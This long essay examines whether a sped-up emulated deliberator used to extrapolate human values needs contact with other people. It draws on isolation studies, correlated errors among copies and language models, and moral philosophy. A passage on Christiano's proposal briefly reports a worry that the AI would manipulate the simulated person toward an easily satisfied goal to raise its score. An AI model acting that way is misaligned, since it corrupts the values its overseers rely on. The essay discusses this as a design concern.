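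The advice that did arrive was often out of date, because mission control was responding to what the crew had been doing several minutes earlier. A deliberator would likewise receive its critics' objections after it had moved on, and it might stop reading them. People who had lived in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston, told Karasinski and colleagues that crews ignored messages from the ground that were outdated or irrelevant to their current task.

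Slow communication also has some advantages. In a laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, reviewed by Karasinski and colleagues, teams took longer to repair a failing system when their messages were delayed, but teams that could talk instantly may have been more likely to make incorrect repairs. In a field exercise, scientists advising a team of explorers were rather "frantic" with a five-minute delay, because they still hoped to influence what the explorers were doing. They were more measured when the delay was longer. Crews trained to write delayed messages rated their exchanges with mission control as highly on delayed days as on normal ones.

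### Six men for 520 days

The longest of these experiments was Mars-500. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) followed six men aged 27 to 38 who lived in a sealed facility in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011 (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*). From day 54 to day 470, the organizers delayed messages to simulate a flight to Mars. The delay reached 20 minutes, according to *Adaptation of the Main Peripheral Artery and Vein to Long Term Confinement*. Every week the men answered questions about their mood and any conflicts, and took a short test of reaction time.

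Over the 17-month mission, the six men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with each other. Two of them reported 85 percent of the conflicts, and the other four reported about seven between them, so the totals are weak evidence that the group as a whole turned against outsiders. One of the two had some symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, though the symptoms reached a mild or moderate level in only eight weeks out of 74. The other developed lasting insomnia and was the only crew member who did badly on the reaction test. Two of the remaining four had unusual sleep patterns, and the last two showed no disturbance.

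Some of the quieter men may have had complaints they didn't report. Before the mission, each man took a test of how favorably people describe themselves. The man with the symptoms of depression scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81. So he may have reported symptoms because he was the unhappiest member of the crew, or only because he was the frankest.

Conflicts with mission control peaked in the month around the simulated landing on Mars. The men reported 23 conflicts before that month and 12 after it. Relations may have improved, or the men may have given up arguing because replies took so long. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a systematic review, gathered conflict records for eight teams and found no consistent trend over time, so other missions don't help much in deciding between these explanations.

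For a sponsor choosing a deliberator, the differences between the six men matter more than the averages. The same 520 days of isolation left two of them apparently unaffected and made another miserable. The result of running a single deliberator could depend heavily on which kind of person it was, and six cases are too few to tell how common each kind is.

### Why did the SIRIUS crew call less?

The clearest figures on withdrawal come from SIRIUS, a series of simulated Moon missions in the same Moscow chambers. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova et al., 2021) reports mainly on SIRIUS-19, in which three women and three men, four Russian and two American, spent 120 days in isolation. The crew could phone mission control without delay during the first ten days and the last ten. From day 11 to day 108, every message took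 five minutes each way.

| Contact from crew to mission control | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls in ten days | 320 | 34 | −89% |
| Time on the phone in ten days | 11 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes | −88% |
| Video messages per week | 200 | 115–120 | about −40% |

The crew called much less often in the second period, but the average call lasted about two minutes in both. The drop in video messages may be larger than it looks, because the crew had to record some of them. If all six members sent a video for the morning and evening planning conferences every day, they would have sent 84 required videos a week. The optional ones would then have fallen from 116 a week to between 31 and 36, or by about 70 percent.

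The content of the crew's statements changed too. The researchers sorted them into more than 20 categories and found that mentions of problems, requests and time pressure had declined significantly. Supolkina and colleagues interpret the pattern as "detachment", which researchers had already described in Mars-500. A detached crew tells the ground less about its needs, makes more decisions on its own and may resist advice. Supolkina and colleagues suggest that people who can't get an opinion confirmed right away begin to distrust the other side. Each side then acts on guesses about what the other thinks, and both become less satisfied with the contact.

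That account is plausible, and it would be bad news for a deliberator whose colleagues take days or years to reply. But the crew's growing experience would explain the SIRIUS figures equally well. In the first ten days the crew was learning to use unfamiliar equipment and had a lot of questions. By the last ten days it had been doing the same work for months. The researchers think that part of the decline reflects growing skill, and that tiredness may also have contributed.

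The timing also makes it hard to blame the delay for the drop in contact. The delay stayed at five minutes for more than three months while contact kept falling, and the crew hardly used the phone after getting it back. Contact rose temporarily around the simulated Moon landing in weeks nine and ten, presumably because there was more to talk about. According to Karasinski and colleagues, Fischer and Mosier found that delay had little effect on how united crews in the same facility felt with mission control. That feeling may have weakened as the mission went on, especially after the midpoint. Karasinski and colleagues reviewed 52 studies, of which only 15 were relevant to spaceflight, varied the delay and reported its effects. They list separating delay from other causes as a task for future research.

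The study also covers only contact with mission control. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't analyze private messages, so the crew may have written to friends and family as much as ever. A deliberator's critics would be somewhere between mission control and friends and family, more like colleagues than supervisors. The deliberator might value their letters for longer than the SIRIUS crew valued instructions about equipment.

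As the crew withdrew from the ground, its cohesion at work rose from 0.56 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 would probably mean that everybody chose everybody else. But its cohesion in leisure time fell from 0.78 to 0.56 after the landing, and some members began to be left out. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* reports that people split into subgroups and became more suspicious of each other at an Antarctic station that researchers monitored for ten months with wearable sensors.

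### Communication habits and judgment

Counting calls shows how often people asked for help, but not whether they made worse decisions without it. The Mars-500 crew made more decisions independently as time went on, but according to Supolkina and colleagues, this was because the men found they could solve problems themselves without harming the mission. A crew may therefore call less often because it has learned to handle more problems, without its judgment getting worse.

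To detect changed judgment, researchers could give an isolated crew and a similar group outside the same mix of good and bad advice, and see whether the crew became worse at telling them apart. Neither Basner's team nor Supolkina's did this. *Team performance in space crews* (2019) reports the closest result, from four crews of four people who each spent 30 days in HERA. Over the month, the crews got better at tasks that required them to coordinate physically or settle disagreements, but worse at creative tasks and at problems with a correct answer.

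The second half of that result is worrying, since discussion had helped most with this kind of problem in the group-reasoning experiments. But the study followed only crews inside the habitat, and people outside might also have done worse after a month of repeated tests. Thirty days is also very short compared with the centuries a deliberator might spend thinking.

Later research added comparison groups. DeChurch (2023) followed the crew of SIRIUS-21, an eight-month mission, alongside two teams that were not isolated. Relations among the crew differed substantially from those in the other teams, as measured by connectedness, hierarchy and the formation of subgroups. This design can separate the effects of isolation from those of working together for eight months. However, the study measured relationships, so it does not show whether the isolated crew reasoned any worse.

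Former crew members have described something more like a change in judgment. Most of the people interviewed for *Living on the edge* realized only afterward that they had lost the ability to put certain things in perspective, because their world had shrunk to a "goldfish bowl" in which small events seemed enormous. A deliberator that lost its sense of proportion in the same way might not know it, and would report its conclusions with full confidence. However, these accounts are memories, and the interviewees had also been short of sleep and unable to leave, which can make people lose perspective even when they have full contact with the outside world.

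### NASA's year-long missions

The most recent evidence comes from CHAPEA, NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog. According to NASA, four volunteers lived in a mock Mars habitat in Houston for 378 days in 2023 and 2024, with round-trip communication delays of up to 44 minutes. A second crew of four entered in October 2025 and left on October 31, 2026. ABC News quotes NASA's Suzanne Bell as saying that the agency planned three missions so that an unusual crew wouldn't distort the results.

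The second crew still had two weeks of evaluations ahead when it came out, so the evidence from that mission so far consists of remarks and a few facts about daily life. Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) reports that Vanessa Wyche, director of the Johnson Space Center, said the delays required "greater independence". Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, had lived with delayed messages for a year, but she said in NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* that a future Mars crew would need a highly integrated ground team.

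Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports that the crew could reach family and friends only by email, and at one point had no outside contact for two weeks. At k = 1,000, a deliberator would go two subjective weeks without a message whenever its correspondents took a 20-minute break. The flight engineer, James Spicer, received more than 4,000 emails during the mission, or over ten a day. If a deliberator's friends wrote just as often by their own calendar, it would get about 80 emails in 378 subjective days at k = 50, and four at k = 1,000. Spicer's mail arrived late, but he still got a full year's worth. None of these experiments reproduced the combination of late and very sparse mail that a deliberator would face.

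Ellis also said that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. Everyone in these studies had companions who thought at the same speed, so the results can't show what would happen to a deliberator without any.

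## Can copies, simulated people or scheduled pauses replace the lost contact?

The crew members in the mock spacecraft had companions who thought at the same speed as they did. The simplest way to give a sped-up deliberator such companions would be to copy it, since the copies could run on the same kind of machine at the same k.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a scheme in which what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking about it for a thousand years. The copies may only take a step of reasoning if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. Carlsmith can't see why the scheme should stop there, since a hundred copies seem safer than ten, a billion years seem safer than a thousand, and the checkers could have checkers of their own. He pictures an army of Joes who can never move, because there is always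 room for another supervisor.

Even one level of checking would be very slow. If the first ten copies took one step a day, they would take about 365,000 steps in their thousand years, and each step would wait 1,000 subjective years for approval. At k = 1,000,000, the answer would take 365 world years. If the checkers' own steps needed the same approval, the answer would take about 133 million world years.

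Carlsmith examines the view that an answer is correct because an ideal process would produce it. On that view, stopping the process at any point seems to risk leaving a mistake in place. This worry doesn't depend on limited computing power, and he distinguishes it from the practical problem of finding a process you would defer to over your current self. A sponsor with a real deliberator has only the practical problem, and can stop adding checkers when more of them no longer improve the answer. Copies reach that point early because they tend to make the same mistakes.

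### What are a thousand copies worth?

Suppose n people estimate a number and each estimate has variance v, a measure of how widely it scatters around the truth. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the n estimates has variance v/n. If any two people's errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average is then only as accurate as one from a smaller number of independent people, and that number is

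effective opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965). When r is 0, knowing one copy's errors doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, all the copies make identical errors. In between, the number of effective opinions cannot exceed 1/r.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as | Upper limit |
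|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At r = 0.5, ten copies provide 91 percent of what an unlimited number could, so there is little reason to run a hundred. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that any set of sources with related errors, not only copies, is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

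The same thing happens when copies vote. Suppose each copy is right 70 percent of the time. On half of all questions the copies follow the same train of thought and give the same answer, and on the other half they reason independently, so r is 0.5. A majority of 1,000 copies would almost always be right on the second half but only 70 percent of the time on the first, or 85 percent overall. More copies wouldn't raise that figure. A unanimous verdict would be less reliable than a majority vote, because a thousand copies that reasoned independently would practically never all agree. Unanimity would come from the shared train of thought, which is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single copy.

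### How correlated are the errors of similar minds?

Nobody has copied a person, so nobody knows what r would be. The closest measurements come from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. On a set of questions answered by 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

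These percentages are not values of r, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared those ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. If r were 0.65 for copies, any number of them would count as at most about 1.5 independent opinions. The correlation may be too high, though, because a careless human rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

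Kohli measured r directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91 percent of these. Equally accurate independent judges would have been right on 99.99 percent of the items they all agreed on.

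These are different models, so their errors are presumably less alike than those of true copies. Asking one model the same question many times is closer to consulting copies. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the same formula to this case and explains that, as samples are added, the group's accuracy approaches a fixed limit, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If a person would usually get a question wrong, a thousand copies voting on it would be wrong almost every time.

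A sponsor who tries to make the copies differ, for example by telling half of them to argue the opposite side, may not remove their shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges counted as only 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the instruction style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors. Copies of a person could live different lives for centuries, which would probably lower r for anything they learned separately, but they would all still start with the original person's mistakes.

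The voting results understate what copies could do, because copies can also argue with each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 91 percent. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98 percent. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses. Where a model had a real reason for its answer, a discussion might have persuaded the others, as it did with the students who worked on the problem about Paul and Linda. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of shared errors, and recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of only counting them.

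Copies should be good at catching slips, since a copy that didn't write an argument has less stake in it. But a premise that seems obvious to the original will seem just as obvious to every copy. A thousand copies of a Jamaican planter would all have expected freed people to refuse work. *The Age of Em* describes a trillion minds copied from about a thousand people, which would have the same limitation on a larger scale.

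Someone who is worse at the subject but makes different mistakes can be a better addition than someone more skilled who makes the same ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group of models with an average accuracy of 72 percent answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81 percent gets it wrong because nearly all its members are GPT models with the same error pattern. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the deliberator should consult others besides its own copies and the people it simulates.

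### A founder with an unlimited computer

Christiano's 2012 proposal lets the deliberator find that company for itself. The definition starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, connected to an idealized computer with unlimited power. The person can use the computer for as long as needed before outputting a number, which the AI in the real world tries to maximize.

In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter objected that a person who was kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend their life on a moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer, might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would not have to live like that. Early on, they would probably create extremely pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. The community could consist of emulations of the same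 person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth.

The first option produces only copies of the founder. The second requires other people's brains, but the definition contains only one brain. The third would mean rerunning something like human history, including its wars and plagues, to produce colleagues. A commenter thought that no moral person would do this. If so, either the founder would refuse and the community would stay small, or the founder would be less moral than the sponsor wanted.

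Others in *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that one person could do the job. The founder would have to create new minds, organize them into a productive society, and keep both their values and the founder's own from drifting. The founder's early choices about where and with whom to live could affect all the later ones. Someone who controlled their whole environment might start by making an attractive companion and then put off the moral question forever.

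Designers could spare the founder most of this by scanning a varied group of people at the start. Each scan would also contain things about the person without the designers having to know them. A scanned Jamaican freedwoman would remember her life under slavery and know which terms of work she would refuse, whereas a character invented by a planter would refuse only what the planter expected, much as the planets in Flint's simulated world behaved only as the astrologers expected.

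The deliberator in Christiano's proposal is cut off partly for safety. One commenter worried that the AI would try to influence the simulated person to give it an easily satisfied goal, which would let it score higher. Another answered that the person's program should accept no outside input and give its result blindly, at least until the people inside knew enough to let the AI in safely. If this is right, restoring contact would also give the AI a way to tamper with the answer. A sealed library and a scanned community don't have this weakness, because both are complete before the AI starts.

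### Could the company distort the deliberator?

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks people could become "very twisted" in an ideal environment, in ways nobody can predict yet. For example, social pressure inside it might go wrong. He argues that because we can already describe such failures from outside, we can't define human values as whatever the process outputs.

Design choices that seem technical could also distort the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about Christiano's proposal, asks whether the simulated person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the ability to suffer from it may be part of what makes people care about others who are hungry. Over hundreds of subjective years, the designer's choice could change the answer. The choice of colleagues could matter too. A commenter on *25 min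 talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially the status games they play with each other. If so, a designer who picks the deliberator's colleagues also picks what those colleagues will admire, which could influence the deliberator's moral views.

The reply to Armstrong was that the people inside can think of these failures too, and can prevent any failure that somebody can anticipate. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, seal off some of their own group, and study them from outside.

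Armstrong called this an "almost fully general counterargument", because it can be used to leave any problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself and did not trust other people to think of them, or to do so before they had changed. Including a wide variety of people would help, but he thought it would also make social failure more likely. Another participant thought the people inside would need some critical set of considerations from the start but could then probably find the rest, so even partial progress on understanding values beforehand would be worth having.

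The middle position seems the most reasonable, because keeping groups separate works much better against some distortions than others. A separate group may notice a fashion that sweeps through another group in its third century, but comparing the groups won't reveal a mistake they all inherited from the founder.

A saved copy of the original person could help in the first case. The sponsor could store it at the start and wake it after each subjective century to review what the deliberator had come to believe. The copy would run at the deliberator's speed, so nobody would have to wait long. But it would have to learn the deliberator's new concepts before it could judge them. If that took decades of lessons from the deliberator, the copy's views might become just as distorted as the deliberator's.

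### Speeding everyone up together

Another remedy for slow colleagues is to run them at the same k as the deliberator. A reply that takes a friend ten minutes to write then arrives in about ten subjective minutes, provided that everyone's hardware is close together. The deliberator would again have people to interrupt it, ask what it meant, and find the gap in a proof before it builds a century of work on it. Yudkowsky's clause about having "grown up farther together" describes a hypothetical version of this, which can include all of humanity at no cost. Actually running 1,000 emulations would cost about 1,000 times as much per subjective year as running one.

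A sped-up society would also restore some of the evidence a lone thinker lacks. At k = 1,000, it could pass a new labor law, live under it for ten subjective years and repeal it, all in under four world days. The deliberator could watch people bargain, cheat and go on strike.

The results would apply best to people like the participants, though. Emulations don't need a harvest, and they might put up with wages or hours that would harm someone with a body and children to feed. Biological processes in the outside world would also still run at their usual speed. It would take as long as ever to see whether a new vaccine protects ordinary people, and a child would need 18 world years to grow up, which is 18,000 years for the group at k = 1,000.

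The group would also miss the objections of anyone it left out. Some people could not afford to join, and others would refuse on principle to have their brains scanned. The refusers probably differ from the volunteers on the kind of question the deliberator is supposed to answer, such as what a good human life consists of. Adding more volunteers would not replace them, for the same reason that adding more models did little for Kohli's panel.

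The participants would also grow apart, as a group, from everyone outside. If one person came back from a century of thought with strange opinions, their old friends would at least notice the change. If all the friends had gone too, the group's shared opinions might seem like common sense to everyone the deliberator knew. The people outside would still have to decide whether to believe the group.

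### Stopping to talk

The remaining remedy is for the deliberator to slow down to human speed at regular intervals and talk to ordinary people. They could be anyone, including people who refused to be scanned, and they would know what had happened since the last meeting.

The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose the deliberator thinks for s subjective hours at speed k, and then talks for h hours at human speed. It experiences s + h hours in total. In the world, the thinking takes s/k hours and the talking takes h, so

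overall speed = (s + h) / (s/k + h).

With one hour of talk for every 30 subjective days of thought, s is 720 and h is 1. At k = 1,000, the overall speed is 721/1.72, or about 419. At k = 1,000,000, it is about 720. Even if the thinking took no time, the overall speed could not exceed 721, because the hour of talk would still take an hour.

| One hour of talk after each | k = 50 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
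|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective day | 17 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Subjective week | 39 | 145 | 169 | 169 |
| 30 subjective days | 47 | 419 | 720 | 721 |
| Subjective year | 50 | 898 | 8,685 | 8,761 |

The overall speed has a ceiling of 1 + s/h. It reaches half that ceiling when k equals s/h, so hardware much faster than that brings little benefit. On the monthly schedule, making the hardware a thousand times faster, from k = 1,000 to k = 1,000,000, less than doubles the overall speed. For a sponsor who wants monthly conversations, how often the deliberator needs them therefore matters far more than faster chips.

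These figures are too optimistic because the colleague also needs time between conversations. At k = 1,000,000, the deliberator's month of thought takes 2.6 seconds. After an hour's discussion, the colleague would have only that long before the deliberator returned with another month of work. At k = 1,000, the break would be 43 minutes. Neither schedule leaves time to look something up in an archive, ask a friend or sleep on an argument.

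If the colleague needs 24 hours between meetings, and the deliberator pauses after its month of thought, each cycle takes 25 world hours. The overall speed is 721/25, or about 29, for any k of 30 or more. A thousand subjective years would take 35 world years and about 12,000 meetings, compared with nine hours if hardware were the only limit.

A sponsor could employ 25 colleagues in rotation, each meeting the deliberator once a day. The overall speed would return to about 720 at k = 1,000,000. But each colleague would see the deliberator only once every 25 subjective months, and would have one hour to understand two years of work and object to it. Adding staff makes the deliberator faster only by making it harder for each colleague to follow its work.

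The same limit applies to world events. If the deliberator must see one year of events for every fifty years it thinks, it can't average much more than 50 times real time, however fast its hardware is.

The amount of contact needed depends on the question. A deliberator working on a theorem might do well with an hour a year, as long as someone like Katz checks the proof before the deliberator builds on it. One designing a labor system would need to talk to workers much more often, and to wait while they tried it. Copies could make each meeting more useful by catching careless mistakes beforehand, leaving more time for disagreements that no copy would raise.

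Faster hardware would make it more tempting to skip the meetings. At k = 1,000,000, a thousand years of thought takes about 17 months on the monthly schedule, nearly all of it spent in conversation, but only nine hours without the meetings. The software company that He and colleagues studied cut back on human review after its output had only doubled. A sponsor who thinks the meetings are worthwhile would do well to commit to them before switching the deliberator on.

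## Should an ideal of reflection include the world and other people?

Regular meetings with ordinary people would slow a deliberator down so much that a sponsor needs a good reason to arrange them. The reason given so far is that other people catch mistakes. Yudkowsky had two other reasons in mind when he wrote that CEV should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell".

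One reason was accuracy, since you will predictably spend your life among other people and a forecast of who you would grow into has to include them. The other was that some social forces make people nicer, and he wanted the extrapolation to include them. He admitted that social life is probably too complicated to predict in practice, but thought the same was true of a single person's wishes.

The aim of forecasting accurately can conflict with the aim of including only good influences. A forecast that aimed only at accuracy would include feuds and mobs as well as friendships. Yudkowsky thought CEV might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show. But somebody has to judge which influences are good, and their judgment depends partly on the influences they have already had.

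The "thought faster" condition alone can isolate a person about as much as the padded cell. Suppose someone has 1,000 serious conversations a year. If we speed up only that person, the number per subjective year falls to 20 at k = 50 and to one at k = 1,000. At k = 1,000,000, the person has one serious conversation every thousand subjective years.

A designer could make this mistake with hypothetical people too. CEV looks for strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, so a designer might extrapolate each person separately, give each one a thousand years to think, and compare the answers at the end. Every answer would then come from someone who had thought alone, and the clause "grown up farther together" would have had no effect. To satisfy both clauses, the designer has to extrapolate people together from the beginning.

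### The same person, alone and in company

Suppose a country is deciding whether to offer everyone a drug that prevents grief and has no other effect. It asks Nora, a doctor, for advice, but she can't make up her mind. Two copies of Nora each think about the question for 1,000 subjective years at k = 1,000, which takes one world year. One copy lives alone with a large library. The other has the same library and thirty friends who run at the same speed, and over the centuries she loses several of them.

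The solitary Nora comes back convinced that grief is useless suffering, and recommends the drug. The Nora who had company has come to see grief as part of loving someone, and recommends against the drug. They agree about every fact, including what the drug does, and neither can find a contradiction in the other's view. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of what real people would conclude.

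If this happened, Nora's reflection would be path-dependent, meaning that its outcome would depend on the order or setting in which she learned and discussed things. This is common in ordinary life. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you fall in with Suzy, a young doctor who admires the Stoics. You follow her to Delaware for her training, and soon you are reading Seneca and have libertarian friends. If you had met someone else, you might now care about quite different things.

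*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, uses path dependence to argue against the whole idea of extrapolating what people want. A forager who wants to hunt well and become chief of the tribe might, in other circumstances, have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The post concludes that there is no set of values a person "really" wants, because a large enough change in circumstances changes the person's values.

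One reply from readers of the post was that the forager and the mathematician might share deeper aims, such as winning respect, and differ only in how they pursue them. Another was that values can depend on circumstances without being arbitrary. Nora might hold that grief is worth having for people with someone to lose and pointless for a hermit, which is a single view with two cases. A third was that we should ask the extrapolated person what the earlier, less informed person should want, rather than what the extrapolated person wants now, much as you can recommend a film you have no wish to see again.

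These replies would explain away many apparent disagreements. If the solitary Nora were asked what people with families should do, she might give the same answer as the other Nora. But the replies can't guarantee agreement, and in the example the two still disagree about the same patient.

Reflection can become stable without leading different people, or different copies, to the same conclusion, as a simple model shows. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same color, and repeats. Red balls represent considerations in favor of the drug and blue balls those against it, so each one that Nora accepts makes similar ones a little more likely to persuade her. After many thousands of draws, the share of red balls hardly changes. But it is equally likely to have settled anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, and two urns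 end up 33 percentage points apart on average.

Contact with the outside changes this. Suppose that one new ball in ten comes from an outside supply that is 70 percent red. Every urn then drifts toward 70 percent red, whatever the early draws were, although the expected gap halves only when the number of balls grows about a thousandfold. If Nora thinks 1,000 times faster and the outside supply doesn't speed up, only about one new ball in 9,000 comes from outside, so the gap would practically never close.

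Real reflection is much more complicated than an urn, but the model shows why a deliberator's settled confidence is weak evidence. The solitary Nora could truthfully report that her view had not moved in 500 years, even though another run might have settled just as firmly on the opposite view. The model doesn't establish whether the outside supply is worth following, because the 70 percent could represent the truth or only what most people happen to think.

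Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He used "spread" for cases in which the extrapolation could come out several ways, and wanted CEV to keep people's options open and wait for them to decide. If spread or inconsistency became too great, he thought a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. On this approach, the AI should do nothing about the drug because the two Noras disagree. Some defenders of CEV are less concerned, and say that an outcome picked at random from those that long reflection could produce would still be much better than most futures.

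However, designers can notice spread in the answers only if they vary the conditions that cause it. If solitude itself pushes people toward the drug, a thousand solitary Noras might all recommend it, and the designers would record firm agreement. They would discover the disagreement only by also running her with other people around.

### Why might solitude be better?

Two of the most influential devices in modern moral philosophy require no conversation. One is the ideal observer. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. It would not have to ask a widow how she feels, because it would already know and could imagine her loss as clearly as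 she experiences it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an "original position" in which people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents, religion or plans in life. Since nobody knows what would benefit them in particular, nobody has anything to bargain for, and the same arguments convince everyone. Rawls concluded that we could treat their agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. One person could therefore do the reasoning alone, at any speed.

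Both devices are meant to remove influences that people usually consider distortions. A solitary deliberator also escapes many of these influences. Nobody can bribe or threaten it, and it has no friends who might think less of it for changing its mind.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, thinks such influences go very deep. He claims that morality is in large part a status game, in which people adopt and defend values to win the respect of others. Admitting that you are playing lowers your status, so people rarely discuss this side of morality. He thinks this reluctance may be impossible to fix, whatever technical and philosophical progress people make.

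If he is right, the thirty friends could explain the second Nora's view. Her group may have admired people who mourned openly and thought the others cold, and over the centuries she learned to value grief because it earned her respect. A group might also admire people who never waver. Its members would then want to protect their views from further reflection, and they could do so for a thousand years while sincerely believing that the result was wisdom.

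Skeptics complain that "status" can explain any opinion after the fact, and that people who use the word rarely define it. To test the explanation on Nora, a sponsor could run her again with friends who admired composure instead of mourning. If she still favored grief, status would be less likely to explain her view. If she now favored composure, the sponsor would have good evidence that the first group had swayed her, though not that composure was the wiser ideal.

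Groups can also be designed to make status matter less. One suggestion is to ask twenty separate groups of philosophers for their conclusions, choose one group at random, and act on its answer only after 30 years. Each group would have a 5 percent chance of influencing anything, and any influence would come too late for its members to enjoy the credit. This might reduce their wish to impress the public, but they would still want to impress each other. For a group running at k = 1,000, the delay would last 30,000 subjective years.

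Solitude would also protect the deliberator from manipulation. Carlsmith considers a test for illegitimate persuasion, which he credits to Carl Shulman, under which you should be suspicious of any process that would have persuaded you regardless of its message. An orator fails this test if they could have convinced you of the opposite just as easily. However, growing up somewhere also fails, since you would have become attached to a different hometown if you had lived there instead, and few people consider their love of home a kind of brainwashing.

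The test also poses a problem for solitude. A person who spends centuries alone may become bored or gloomy, or get used to an idea by rereading their own notes. Any of these could change their values regardless of how good the arguments were. Nora would also keep her memories of other people. She grew up playing the same social games as everyone else, and could go on trying to impress people she had not seen for 900 years.

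A more serious problem with using Firth and Rawls to defend a sped-up hermit is that the figures they describe are detached from their own interests but not cut off from relevant information. Firth's observer knows everything except the moral answer. Rawls's parties don't know who they are, but they know general facts about politics, economics and human psychology. A solitary em has almost the opposite combination. It knows exactly who it is and has kept its temperament and loyalties, but it gets hardly any news or testimony.

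An admirer of Firth has no reason to prefer the solitary Nora just because she was alone. It matters more whether she can still imagine bereavement vividly after 1,000 years with nobody to lose. If she can't, her calm about grief may be a kind of ignorance, but if she can, her distance from the friends' expectations counts in her favor. An admirer of Rawls would ask whether either Nora let her own situation influence her advice, and probably both did.

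### What do the people affected have to say?

If the country follows Nora's advice, many people who had no part in either reflection will be affected. Immanuel Kant asked whether you could will that everyone follow your rule. Habermas (1998) points out that Kant addressed this question to a single "you", which gives the impression that each of us could apply the test privately.

Habermas argues that testing a rule demands more than Kant's private test. Each person has to take up everyone else's perspective and ask whether all of them could will the rule from where they stand. He says this calls for a rational discussion among everyone concerned. He also says that an isolated judge has a greater burden of justification than Kant's test would impose, though he doesn't rule out judging alone.

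When the solitary Nora applies the private test to the drug, she asks whether she could will a world without grief, and answers that she could. But a widower might say that taking the drug would feel like betraying his wife, but that he would also dread friends asking why he hadn't taken it. A mother whose child has died might say that she can't work or look after her other children, and that people who praise grief have no idea what it is like. Nora has to learn these things from them, or from a good enough model of them.

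A second reason to include other people is that they often care about being asked, even when the answer is obvious. Even if Nora could predict everything the widower would say, he might object that the decision was partly his and that she had made it for him. A friend who sells your old car without telling you has wronged you a little, even if you would have agreed to the sale.

A defender of the isolated deliberator can reply that this theory relies on imagination too. Nobody has ever held a discussion that included everyone affected, gave them all equal power and lasted until they had heard every argument. Infants and people not yet born can't take part in one. Anyone who applies the test has to imagine what people would accept under better conditions, and the defender can ask why one person could do that for the unborn but not for the widower. Both Habermas and philosophers who study his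 theory have recognized the tension between its demand for real participants and its demand for ideal conditions.

The reply is convincing in principle about information, because the deliberator could learn from an accurate model whatever the widower would say. But nobody has such models, and a deliberator who invents the other side of a conversation is likely to hear only what it expects. The reply is a much weaker answer to the widower's complaint that nobody asked him, because he has not consented even if a model perfectly predicts that he would.

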